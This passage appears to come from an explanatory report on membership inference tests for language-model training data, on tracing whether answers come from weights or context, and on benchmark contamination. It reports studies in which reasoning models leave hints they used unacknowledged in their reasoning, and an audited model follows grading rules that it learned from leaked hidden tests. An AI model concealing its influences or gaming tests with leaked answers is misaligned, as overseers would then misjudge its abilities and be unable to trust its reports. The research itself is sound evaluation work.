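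### From a low loss to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test flags any text on which the model's loss is below some threshold, because training on a text usually lowers the loss on it. But many texts have a low loss because they are easy to predict. A model can easily predict the alphabet, for example, even on a page it never trained on.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that the loss test can fail badly on an image classifier. When half the images came from the training data and half did not, the test was right 60 percent of the time. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48 percent of the time. It was always right about the 1 percent with the highest loss. A high loss was therefore good evidence that an image had not been in the training data, but a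 very low loss was no evidence that it had.

Their alternative, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, takes into account how difficult each text is:

1. The tester trains many reference models that resemble the target model, half of them with the text in their data and half without it.
2. The tester measures every reference model's loss on the text, then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with it and another to the rest.
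3. The tester measures the target model's loss on the text and compares the heights of the two curves at that point.

The result is a ratio:

Λ(x) = p(observed loss | trained with x) ÷ p(observed loss | trained without x)

A ratio above 1 favors membership. Here is an invented example in which all the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Text | Average loss, trained with it | Average loss, trained without it | Target model's loss | Λ |
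|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge article | 2.60 | 2.80 | 2.60 | 7.4 |
| A page with the alphabet | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 1.0 |

The alphabet page has a much lower loss than the bridge article, but its loss is about equally likely whether or not the model trained on the page. The bridge article's loss is two standard deviations below the average for models that never trained on it, so that loss is e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the model trained on the article as if it didn't.

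LiRA makes the same comparison as counterfactual memorization, but uses it to infer whether a text was in a model's unknown training data. It takes a lot of computation, since Carlini and colleagues used up to 256 reference models. They also describe a version that takes less computation and needs only models trained without the text, which the tester can prepare before knowing which text to check.

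### How well the tests work on language models

Researchers usually summarize a test's performance by its area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the hit rate (the share of training texts that the test flags) against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

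It was long unclear whether membership tests did poorly on language models because the tests were weak or because there was little to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on samples of a large web collection. The reference models were trained on more than 20 billion tokens.

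In the main experiment, models trained on each text once, with 20 tokens of data per parameter, and each test used 128 reference models. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its highest AUC was only 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. Its lowest was 0.547, for one with 489 million, and AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

Repeating the training data made detection easier. When the researchers trained a 140-million-parameter model on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect than earlier ones, which is consistent with a text's effect on the model fading as training continues.

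These conditions were close to ideal for the tester because the researchers knew the target model's design and training method and could draw on the same pool of text. Nobody outside the company has that combination of knowledge and access for a commercial model. On the other hand, commercial models are far larger, and these results don't show how detectable their training data would be.

AUC can also be misleading. Carlini and colleagues imagine a test that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is only about 0.51, yet it exposes the people it identifies. They recommend reporting the hit rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. At that rate, LiRA detected only 1.4 percent of the training sentences of a small GPT-2 model, even though the model had trained on them 20 times.

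Hayes and colleagues found that even the highest scores were unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 287 were not in it. The 713 that LiRA correctly identified were still impractical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting the model to produce the chosen passage.

Tests that need less compute do no better on average. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It matched training texts with texts absent from the training data on wording, and where possible on date and quality, until a simple classifier that saw only the words could not tell the two groups apart. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by one of the oldest tests, which adjusts the model's loss on a text for how far the zlib program can compress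 that text. This roughly corrects for easy, repetitive texts without training any reference models.

GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, was a large exception to this average. The better tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on it, and the zlib test reached 0.99 with the largest model. Ordinary web pages about math were much harder to detect. The number of copies doesn't explain this, since one set of web pages appeared nine times in the data and was still harder to detect than a set of math solutions that appeared 1.5 times on average. An AUC of 0.7 is therefore not a general ceiling, and a test's performance on one kind of text is a poor guide to its performance on another.

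### Why base rates matter

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. The test has a 30 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false positive rate. It flags 30 of the 100 articles that were in the data and 90 of the 900 that were not, so only a quarter of the 120 flagged articles were in the training data.

In general, if π is the share of candidates that were in the data, h the hit rate and f the false positive rate, then:

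Share of flags that are correct = πh ÷ [πh + (1 − π)f]

If 500 of the 1,000 articles were in the data, the same test would give 150 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 75 percent of the flags would be correct. Researchers often use an even split like this, which makes the flags look more trustworthy than they would be in many real cases. Hayes and colleagues also used an even split, and 71 percent of their top-scoring texts had been in the data. With the same error rates, that share would have been about 22 percent if only a tenth of their candidates had been in the data. Even the bridge article's ratio of 7.4 would raise a 10 percent prior probability to only 45 percent.

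The false positive rate may also be higher than the tester intended. An outsider has to choose the threshold using reference models, because the target model's scores on its own training data aren't available. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, studied this in classifiers for images and shopping records. In one test on images, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001 percent but got an average of 0.033 percent. On average, 91 percent of flags were correct when a tenth of the candidates were in the training data, and 67 percent when a hundredth were.

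The tester rarely knows π. For a news site, π may be close to 0 or 1, because a developer's crawler probably either skipped the site or took most of it. Treating every article as a separate case ignores that information.

### Can a test prove that a model trained on a particular text?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these tests cannot prove a commercial model was trained on a particular text. Someone who accuses a developer must show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag this particular text if the same developer had trained the same model without it.

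A test's false positive rate for a text is how often it would flag the text if the model had not been trained on it. Measuring this rate directly would mean retraining the model many times without the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and repeated training would be far too expensive even if they did. Testers instead run the test on other texts that they know were absent from the training data and count how many it flags.

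This can give the wrong answer even if the other texts are absent from the training data. For example, models trained without the bridge article might still give it a low loss half the time by chance, while always giving other absent articles a high loss. A tester who checks the other articles would estimate a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for the bridge article would be 50 percent.

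The usual choice of comparison texts creates a more predictable error. Testers often use texts published after the model's training cutoff, because the model can't have trained on them. But these texts mention newer people and events, so the model may assign older texts a higher probability even if it never trained on them. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a study in which a classifier separated older from newer texts well without querying the model. When researchers tested Pythia models on properly matched texts, the results were barely better than chance.

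Poor matching can hide a real signal or create a false one. Shi and colleagues reran their tests without the matching rules. On a collection of web pages about math, the plain loss test's AUC rose by 0.29 and the zlib test's fell by 0.31. The largest change for any test was 0.42.

Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the problem, but only for a narrow range of dates. Stated cutoffs are often imprecise, and a developer may have last collected a given site a year before the stated date. The site's articles from just before the cutoff would then be missing from the data, even though older ones were included.

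A similar flaw affects a recent test that uses the model's weights. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights slightly to make an answer less probable and measures how the model's activations shift. The researchers report much better results than earlier tests. But their "members" were facts on which they had fine-tuned the model, while their "non-members" were either false answers or facts about later events. A model may well react differently to true and false answers without any fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from training.

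Another test compares a model's loss on a published text with its loss on unpublished drafts. But the published version is usually better written, which could explain a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues point out a deeper problem, which is that publishing a text also changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the book would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites are full of the name. A fair comparison would require a model trained on a web where those pages were about Leo Osborne.

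That model has been exposed to some of the book under the content definition, but an author who alleges copying has to show that the model was exposed to the text itself. Membership tests also tend to flag near-copies. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a developer could use such errors in court to discredit an auditor.

Membership tests still have uses despite this argument. Researchers who train their own models can measure the tests' error rates directly, and Zhang and colleagues accept the tests for checking privacy protections and for narrowing down a list of candidates. A high score might also justify asking a developer for records, but it can't support a precise claim such as "there is only a 1 percent chance that this test is wrong about a commercial model".

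### Random marks planted in advance

A tester can calculate a false positive rate if the owner of a text hides a canary in the page before publishing it. A canary is a string picked at random from a large set. After the model's release, the tester ranks the canary among the other strings in the set by the model's loss on each.

Say the publisher of the bridge article adds a random nine-digit code. Later, a tester compares it with 9,999 other random codes and finds that the real one has the lowest loss. If the model had no exposure to the code, it had no reason to favor it, so the chance of this result was at most 1 in 10,000. More generally, with a set X of possible strings and a rule that counts the k best ranks as a positive result:

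False positive rate ≤ k ÷ |X|

The proof is that at most k strings can occupy any model's k best ranks, so the publisher's random choice is one of them with a probability of at most k ÷ |X|. The tester therefore doesn't need to retrain the model or know what else was in its data.

The canary string must be chosen at random and must not influence other pages. If another site copied the article along with its canary, the model may have trained on that copy. A positive result would then prove that the model was exposed to the canary, but not that the developer took it from the publisher. A negative result is weak evidence that the article wasn't in the training data, because the developer may have removed hidden strings when cleaning the data, and a canary that appears only once may leave no detectable trace. The biggest limitation is that canaries can't test texts that were already published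 without one.

Watermarks can also help test whether a model was trained on a text. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then writes or rewrites the text to use words from one list slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up the preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, a tester can detect this even when only 5 percent of the training text has the watermark.

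For texts without such marks, they recommend the completion test described earlier, using only a few short prompts and a long, hard-to-guess passage. The same cautions about predictable text and near-copies apply.

### Tests on a whole dataset

A difference too small to be useful for one text can be convincing when measured across thousands. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) applies this idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has trained on the file may assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled version, while a model that has never trained on it should not.

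Suppose a tester shuffles the questions 999 times, and the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to any shuffled one. If all orders were equally natural, this would happen by chance only once in 1,000 tests. The method detected a benchmark of 1,000 questions that appeared only a few times in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. When the researchers tested four popular models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

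*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the order test to several open models and got almost the opposite result. At a significance threshold of 0.001, every model except the base version of Google's Gemma showed signs of contamination. Contamination is one explanation, but the test is valid only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If related questions are next to each other in the file, any competent model will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. The test also misses contamination when a developer shuffles the questions before training.

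Dataset inference is more general and doesn't depend on order. The tester calculates and combines several membership scores for each text in a suspect collection and in a comparison collection that was definitely not in the training data. A statistical test then shows whether the suspect texts score differently on average. The method only works if the two collections are otherwise alike, because adding more texts also makes the test more sensitive to any other small difference between them.

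Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed that even a random split of one blogger's posts can produce collections too different for the test to work. They shuffled the posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them, and divided the rest into a "suspect" collection and a comparison collection. The model had trained on neither, but in all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly found that it had trained on the suspect posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier trained to tell the two collections apart by their text alone had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59.

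The researchers propose generating the comparison texts instead. They train a text generator on the suspect collection and use it to write new endings for passages from that collection. Then they train two classifiers to separate real from generated text. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the target model's membership scores. If the second classifier does better, that is evidence that the target model was trained on the collection. In their experiments, this method detected real training data with few false alarms.

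This is a sensible way to correct for differences in style, but it doesn't address the Harry Potter objection. Nobody has quoted or reviewed the generated texts online, so a model could have learned more about the real ones from pages that quote or review them. The classifier sees only the text, so it would not correct for that.

### Tests that use only the model's output

Most of these methods need the probabilities that a model gives to tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use only generated text. They give the model the start of a document, collect many continuations, and measure how much of the real ending consists of runs of words that also appear in each continuation. Because accidental matches should be rare, they can use the highest result as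 the score. Unlike the completion test, this method counts partial matches.

On Wikipedia passages, the method had an AUC of about 0.64 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier test that also used only the model's output. But the passages came from before 2017 and after 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that such a split can create false signals. They also built a harder set from old and new versions of the same articles, which removes differences in topic but not the difference in date.

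The method worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o, which the researchers interpret as a sign of better privacy protection. Newer models may also retain traces that this test doesn't detect. Shi and colleagues found that other tests based on a model's answers or the variety of its outputs performed close to chance on matched texts, but they did not test n-gram coverage.

### Searching open training data

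When a developer publishes the training data, researchers can search it for a text instead of inferring whether the text was included. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, a search index that quickly finds runs of tokens of any length in a very large collection. For each candidate text, they looked up every 13-gram in the full training data of OLMo 2 and calculated the share that appeared there. They accepted a text as absent only if the share was below 20 percent, whereas an earlier benchmark had allowed up to 80 percent.

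Even the texts accepted as absent shared an average of 5.3 percent of their 13-grams with the training data. Whether a text counts as absent therefore depends on the matching rule, but anyone can check the rule and repeat the search. Unlike the other methods, a search can also give strong evidence that a text was not in the data.

A search covers only the published data. If the developer left out a later stage of training, the search will miss any text that was added only at that stage. Shi and colleagues considered the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 families the only ones with complete data for every stage. Because a search relies on shared wording, it will also miss most translations and paraphrases.

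### Access, assumptions and strength of evidence

Researchers often describe a tester's access as black-box, gray-box or white-box, but they use the terms differently. For Shi and colleagues, gray-box access means being able to see token probabilities. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, use it for a tester who has part of the training data. Their white-box tester has all of it, which, as they point out, makes the test unnecessary. It is clearer to list what each method needs:

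| Method | What the tester needs | What must be true | Value of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or zlib score | Token probabilities | Comparison texts differ only in membership | Weak for a single text |
| LiRA | Token probabilities and many reference models | The reference models closely resemble the target | Moderate in experiments, uncertain for commercial models |
| Random canary | Token probabilities and a string planted before data collection | The choice was random and the string didn't spread | Strong, with a known limit on false positives |
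| Order test | Token probabilities for a whole dataset | Every order is equally natural | Strong for the dataset, but not for one question |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities, many texts and a comparison collection | The collections match almost perfectly | Strong in principle, but easily wrong |
| N-gram coverage | Generated text | Absent texts would be equally hard to continue | Weak unless the match is long and hard to guess |
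| Search of open data | The complete training data | The published data are complete and the matching rule is clear | Close to conclusive for that wording |

The bridge article's publisher therefore has good options before publication but few afterwards. If the article went online without a canary and the model can't recite it, the developer's records are probably better evidence than any score.

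## Testing whether an answer came from the weights or the context

Suppose a model has the bridge article in its input and answers "1934". The developer's records might show that the article was also in the training data, but they wouldn't show whether this answer came from the weights or the context. To find out, a tester usually changes one of them and asks again.

### Changing the input

A tester can change what the model has in front of it in four ways, and each possible outcome leaves something open:

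| Intervention | Outcome | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the article | Still "1934" | The weights are enough | Whether the model used the article while it was there |
| Remove the article | A wrong answer, or none | The original answer depended on the article | Whether the year is in the weights but hard to recall |
| Change the year in the article to 1951 | "1951" | The article can determine the answer | Which source the model uses when they agree |
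| Change the year in the article to 1951 | "1934" | The model used its weights | Whether it overlooked the article or rejected it |
| Allow searches, but remove every page that supports the answer | A wrong answer | Searching didn't produce the answer without those pages | Whether the remaining pages misled the model |
| Ask about an event after the cutoff | A correct answer | The context probably supplied it | Whether the model guessed, or the stated cutoff is wrong |

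The tester can remove the article by deleting it or by replacing it with an unrelated text of the same length. These methods may give different results, because even an unrelated text can stop a model from giving an answer stored in its weights. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study of six models in which this happened in more than 60 percent of cases. If the model fails with the unrelated text but succeeds with no text, the year was in its weights and the unrelated text kept the model from giving it.

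Fu and colleagues found that longer inputs make models rely more on their weights, so a replacement test on one paragraph may be weak evidence of how a model handles a hundred pages.

Invented facts avoid many of these problems. *The Library Theorem* (2026) gave an agent a two-level index to a store of pages. With familiar encyclopedia content, its accuracy fell from 90 percent on small stores to 27 percent on a store of 200 items, because it often answered from memory instead of reading the page. The same design scored 100 percent with numbers the agent couldn't have known.

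With real questions, the tester should at least measure how many the model can answer without any documents. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) did this for 3,869 questions before choosing a model to write answers from search results. Without evidence, a DeepSeek model got 36.65 percent exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58 percent, so the researchers chose Qwen. They took DeepSeek's score as a sign of contamination, but a model can know an answer without having trained on the test. Qwen also answered some questions without evidence, so some of its correct answers may not have needed the search results.

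### When either source would have been enough

The hardest case is one where the model knows the year and also has the article. Imagine these probabilities of answering "1934":

| | Article in the input | No article |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the article | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Not trained on it | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Removing the article from the input lowers the probability of the answer by 0.02, removing it from the training data lowers it by 0.01, and removing it from both lowers it by 0.98. Either of the first two tests alone would make the source it removed seem unimportant. We could split the credit about evenly between the two sources, but that would be an accounting convention and wouldn't show which one the model had used.

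Comparing an answer with the input also doesn't show whether the answer came from the weights or the context. Tao and colleagues gave nine models long lists of familiar facts. The input supported about 70 percent of the statements in the models' answers, but the models could have recalled many of those from their weights.

Experiments inside a model can give better evidence of whether an answer came from the weights or the context. Farahani and Johansson (2024) studied Atlas, an older system that retrieves documents before answering. Their paper, *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, used causal mediation analysis, which changes internal activations and measures the effect on the output. When Atlas could get the answer from either its weights or the context, it relied more on the context.

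### LiveBrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applied several of these interventions to search agents, which are models that send queries and read pages over many steps. It first tested models without any tools on existing benchmarks, including BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions are meant to require long searches. It counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5 percent of BrowseComp, and the average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9 percent.

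Next, the researchers let models search a fixed library of documents for a subset of BrowseComp, after removing every document that supported the right answer. All six models did worse than they had with no tools:

| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
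| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared, this time with the supporting documents available. For every model, this information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page in more than half of the queries, and the share rose above 60 percent later in the search. When a model did retrieve a supporting document, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

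The researchers call this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. In their view, agents guess an answer from memory and then search mainly to confirm it.

They therefore wrote 335 new questions, each of which depended on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They took the facts from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities, and left out events that had made world headlines. Reviewers searched for older pages that also answered each question, and discarded the question if those pages could replace all the recent evidence. They also discarded any question that any of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

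Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0 and 43.2 percent per attempt, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops of about 14 to 36. People solved 31 percent of the new questions and 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions they tried.

### Reliance on memory or distraction?

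The closed-book results are solid evidence that BrowseComp scores measure both knowledge and search skill, because a model without tools can't have found its answers by searching. The results with blocked searches are harder to interpret. If the agents had trusted their memory, they would have kept their correct answers and their scores would hardly have fallen, so something made them give up those answers.

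The models may have dropped a correct guess when they couldn't confirm it, as the researchers suggest. This isn't obviously a mistake, since someone who searches a good library for the Dunmarrow Bridge and finds no mention of 1934 should become less sure of the year.

Distraction is just as plausible. The library still held irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. These could have led an agent to replace a correct guess with a wrong answer, and unrelated text alone can make a model less able to recall what it knows. The instructions also differed. The prompt used without tools included an instruction to make a best guess when uncertain, whereas the default search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. The search instructions may have discouraged models from giving answers they remembered but couldn't support.

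A tester could separate these explanations by running the search prompt with a tool that returns nothing, then with one that returns only irrelevant pages, and then with the hard negatives added. A large drop at the first step would suggest that the prompt or the lack of confirmation was the cause, while a drop at the last step would suggest that misleading documents were.

A query can start from a model's reasoning without the model knowing the answer, just as a good researcher forms hypotheses before looking things up. The origin of the queries therefore doesn't establish whether the answer came from the weights or the context. The low use of retrieved evidence is more worrying, but it could result from either poor reading or sticking to a guess.

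The low scores on the new questions are better evidence that prior knowledge helps on BrowseComp. The human results make it unlikely that the new questions are simply harder, though agents may handle obscure, recent pages worse than people do. The claim that older benchmarks no longer predict the rankings is too strong. The rank correlation between the new questions and BrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With 11 models, that difference could easily be chance.

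Questions about recent events also go out of date. The paper appeared in May 2026, before the training cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, so anyone testing that model on these questions should first repeat the closed-book test.

### Tracing an answer to particular texts

Context attribution looks for the parts of the input that an answer depended on. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, describe one such method, ContextCite, which deletes parts of the context and fits a simple model to the results. In outline, the tester deletes many random sets of sentences, measures how probable the original answer remains each time, and fits an equation:

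score of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is still in the input and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is its estimated contribution. Deleting random sets of sentences is better than deleting one at a time because two sentences might both give the year. Removing only one of them then changes nothing, but some of the random sets will remove both.

This method only compares parts of the input with one another. If the model also learned the year in training, it gives the same answer whichever parts are deleted. The contributions are then close to zero and the constant b accounts for the rest, even though the model may have copied the year from the article.

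Training-data attribution asks the same question about the training texts. Researchers estimate the effect with influence functions instead of retraining the model without each text. For a training text z, an answer q and N training texts:

rise in the loss on q without z ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The matrix H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change. The estimate is positive if training on z pushed the weights in a direction that also makes q more probable. But H is far too large to compute exactly for a big model, and the formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss. A second copy of the bridge article in the data can also hide the effect of the first.

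A simpler method is to search the training data for the answer's wording. A text with a long, unusual match may well be the source, but a match for a short answer like "1934" is almost no evidence.

Augenstein reports that two attribution methods gave different explanations of what knowledge a prediction relied on. Instance attribution looks for influential training examples, while neuron attribution looks for influential units inside the model. Most of the neurons examined could be removed without much effect on the predictions, so a neuron that looks influential isn't necessarily where the model stores the fact.

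### Probing the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model had recalled an answer or read it in a passage, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first checked whether a model could name a person or thing without seeing the passage that named it. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

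The best probes scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only the text of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some of the probes' success but not most of it. A simple probe also scored 92 percent or more on two other sets of questions.

The probe's score fell to 0.72 when the researchers put the correct answer in an unrelated passage, and a more complex probe did little better than guessing. This suggests that the probes partly detect whether the answer appears in the input.

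When a model knew the answer and also had a relevant passage, the probe classified 87.1 percent of answers as coming from the context. That fits the result for Atlas, but nobody knows the right label in these cases. The researchers trained the probe on examples with only one usable source, and it may not work the same way when both are available. Each model also needs its own probe, and testers need access to the model's activations.

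### Asking the model where its answer came from

The easiest test is to ask the model. Afendulev and colleagues had four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters each read a short document, answer a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then report whether the answer had come from the document or its own knowledge.

To find out how the models produced these reports, the researchers edited the KV cache, the stored keys and values, after the answer but before the question about its source. Removing or replacing the document at this point never changed a report in the main experiment. They then compared two runs in which the model had answered "Paris", one with a document that stated the answer and one with a sentence about snow. Copying the stored keys and values for the question and answer from one run to the other changed the report every time, although every word stayed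 the same. The models were therefore using a trace left over from answering rather than rereading the document.

This doesn't show that the reports are accurate. The researchers kept only runs with the expected answer and report, which were 92 to 100 percent of runs in most conditions. When the document said the capital was Paris, they expected the model to name the document as its source, even though it could already answer without it. A model that named every relevant document as its source, whether or not it had used the document, would pass. The researchers accept that the trace may record that evidence was available, that the model used it, or both. The trace has some connection with use, because changing the same internal values while the model was answering switched the source of its answer in 51 to 85 percent of cases.

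Models can also lose track of sources within a conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six open models complete word pairs. The user supplied some of the second words, and the model supplied the others. When asked straight away, the models always recognized their own words. When asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they recognized only 38 percent of their own words and 76 percent of the user's. Both kinds of word were in the context, so this is only indirect evidence about whether models can tell context from training.

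Reasoning models don't always mention what influenced them either. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 of them hints in the input and checked whether their reasoning acknowledged the hints. The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often, but still only 78 to 79 percent of the time.

It is harder for a model to identify where it learned a fact than whether it used a document in its context. It can't look up its training texts, so if asked for the source of a fact about a bridge, it may name a plausible newspaper that never mentioned the bridge. Its answer can suggest where to look, but it isn't evidence that the newspaper was the source.

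### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could ignore its training on request, a tester could see what it answers from the context alone. People who evaluate forecasting would benefit most, because they could test models on past events instead of waiting for new ones.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told three models to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. This worked for about 82.5 percent of direct questions about later facts, but only 19.2 percent of questions where the later fact mattered indirectly. For example, a model imitating a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hadn't happened yet. Reasoning models succeeded on about 48 to 72 percent of these indirect questions.

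Better prompts can help models answer as if they knew nothing after a cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with the cutoff set at or before the year of the event, the success rate rose from 72.0 to 89.5 percent.

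But a model can pass this test by using the knowledge it is supposed to ignore. With a cutoff of 1800, for example, it can appear ignorant of a battle by recalling that it took place in 1805, after the cutoff, and answering "No".

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some resolved before all the models' training cutoffs and others after. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap between them.

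The later questions weren't much harder for human forecasters, who scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one (lower is better). On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the outcomes, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended before then, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that neither model's training data covered.

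Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Nearly 99 percent of the reasoning models' explanations avoided any reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others, 0.097 compared with 0.067. They had succeeded on the Olympics type of question, where a model only had to switch to the other answer. Forecasting also requires a model to be as uncertain as one that really doesn't know, and a forecast that shifts slightly toward the right outcome scores better.

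A more reliable test uses a model that never learned the facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained small models on anonymized text. On one closed-book test, a 3-billion-parameter version answered 3.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 40.3 percent for the same design trained on ordinary text. If such a model has the bridge article in its input and answers "1934", the article is almost certainly the source.

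## Benchmark contamination in training and during search

Contamination is exposure to a benchmark's questions or answers that makes a model's score a poor measure of the ability being tested. The score may be higher than the model's ability warrants. Exposure can happen during training, if the questions are in the data, or during the test, if an agent finds them online.

### When exposure makes a score misleading

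Having seen a test makes a model's score too high only if the exposure left a trace in the model, the model used that trace to answer, and using it isn't part of the ability that the test should measure. People often argue that a score must be too high from the exposure alone.

Training on benchmark questions often affects a model's accuracy on them, but the effect can fade with further training and later return. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added benchmark questions with their answers to a model's pretraining data. The effect on accuracy grew with the number of repetitions and shrank as training continued on other text, though it was still statistically significant much later for questions that had appeared 144 times. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a contaminated model's lead over a clean one narrowed with further pretraining, but fine-tuning on the relevant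 kind of task brought it back.

Contamination during fine-tuning can raise benchmark scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary problems plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The model then averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent after fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary problems alone. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million ordinary problems gave a higher average, 61.2 percent. Exposure doesn't always help. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that older models generally did better on contaminated questions from two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, but hardly any better on those from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

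A model may also answer without using a trace in its weights. The clearest evidence that it does use one is a mistake that only someone who knew the test would make. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an audit of the model Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands. In 23.3 percent of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, which its predecessor never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

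Testers can also disguise a familiar task and see whether the score falls. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from well-known open-source projects. They reworded the tasks, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes didn't lower the success rate on tasks newer than the models, although the models needed more steps, so the disguise itself doesn't seem to make tasks much harder. But the drop could reflect familiarity with famous projects as well as memory of particular fixes, and a programming test might reasonably reward familiarity with a project.

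### Leaked answers and legitimate knowledge

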